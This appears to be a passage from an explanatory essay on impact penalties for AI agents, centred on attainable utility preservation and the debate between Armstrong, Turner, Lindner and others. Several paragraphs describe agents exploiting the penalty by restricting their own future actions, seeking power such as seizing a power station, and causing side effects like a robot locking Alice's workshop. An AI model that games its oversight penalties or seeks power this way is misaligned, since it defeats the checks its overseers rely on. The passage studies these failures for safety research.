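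These examples are simple gridworlds that Armstrong analyzed by hand. He acknowledges that an agent in a richer environment would have to satisfy many more constraints, especially with a large set of auxiliary rewards. But it would also have many more actions to choose from, and it would only need to reduce the penalty.

Turner replied by proposing to use the agent's specified reward as its only auxiliary reward. An agent can exploit a gap between the ability it wants and the ability that determines its penalty, so he tried to make them the same. Because the penalty can only subtract from the specified reward, the agent can never collect more after penalties than its attainable utility under that reward. Limiting this attainable utility should therefore also limit what the agent can collect after penalties. He also dropped the penalty for losses in attainable utility.

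Armstrong answered that the agent could still restrict its own future actions, which changes the attainable utility. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive. He didn't think the objection was fatal, because earlier objections to his method had turned out to be problems with particular design choices. But he accepted that this one had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix. In his thesis two years later, Turner doesn't claim to offer a reliable way of preventing agents from seeking power.

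The proposed repair also gives up the method's original purpose. A penalty based only on the specified reward no longer protects the vase, because that reward doesn't depend on whether the vase is whole. Critics made the same point in the online discussion and said that a good impact measure must be able to avoid side effects.

More recent proposals rely less on a single measure of the agent's abilities. Nayebi's design ranks deference to people and a working off-switch above that measure. The overseers in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* could score an action by its effect on Alice.

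### Can a measure do without values?

Considerate agents need to know something about what other people want. Impact penalties are meant to avoid this need, but Lindner and colleagues argue that this is impossible. They divide the reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its environment. Using a penalty to approximate the second part assumes that people have already arranged things to suit themselves. But the second part depends on whether a change is good, bad or neutral, which can't be determined from the size of the change.

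In their example, an agent running a chemical plant could cause harm by choosing a more toxic reaction because it produces less waste. The agent could also miss a benefit, because the penalty would discourage it from removing carbon dioxide from the air even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

Better prediction can make matters worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine foresees more of the small consequences of each action, and a value-free penalty may count all of them. Making the agent worse at prediction isn't a sensible solution, since it has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

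Designers could build values into attainable utility preservation by choosing auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about. But to cover every case, these rewards would have to approximate the missing part of the true reward in every state. Lindner and colleagues point out that designers could then misspecify the auxiliary rewards too.

The same difficulty is also the best argument for a value-free measure, because a penalty that depends on another attempt to write down everything people want may fail for the same reason as the specified reward. Turner has said that value neutrality was a big part of what excited him about attainable utility preservation, and random auxiliary rewards prevented several side effects in his gridworlds.

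Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate distribution over people's value functions may lead their agent to harm the people it is supposed to consider. Somebody could also set the caring coefficients so that the agent deliberately makes others worse off.

A missed benefit isn't a strong objection to neutrality, since people who want carbon dioxide removed can make that the agent's task. The toxic waste is a stronger objection, because the penalty itself favors the more harmful reaction. Neutrality is easier to defend when the danger is an agent gaining a lot of power. Taking over a power station would help with many goals, so a measure could detect it without information about people's goals. The toxicity of the waste matters to people living nearby, but it may not affect what the agent can do.

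As a compromise, Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask its designer about a high-penalty action instead of treating it as bad. A person would then decide whether the change was welcome, so the agent wouldn't need a complete model of human values. But the agent would ask only if the measure detected the change. The robot that locked Alice's workshop would have incurred a penalty of at most 0.02, so it probably wouldn't have asked.
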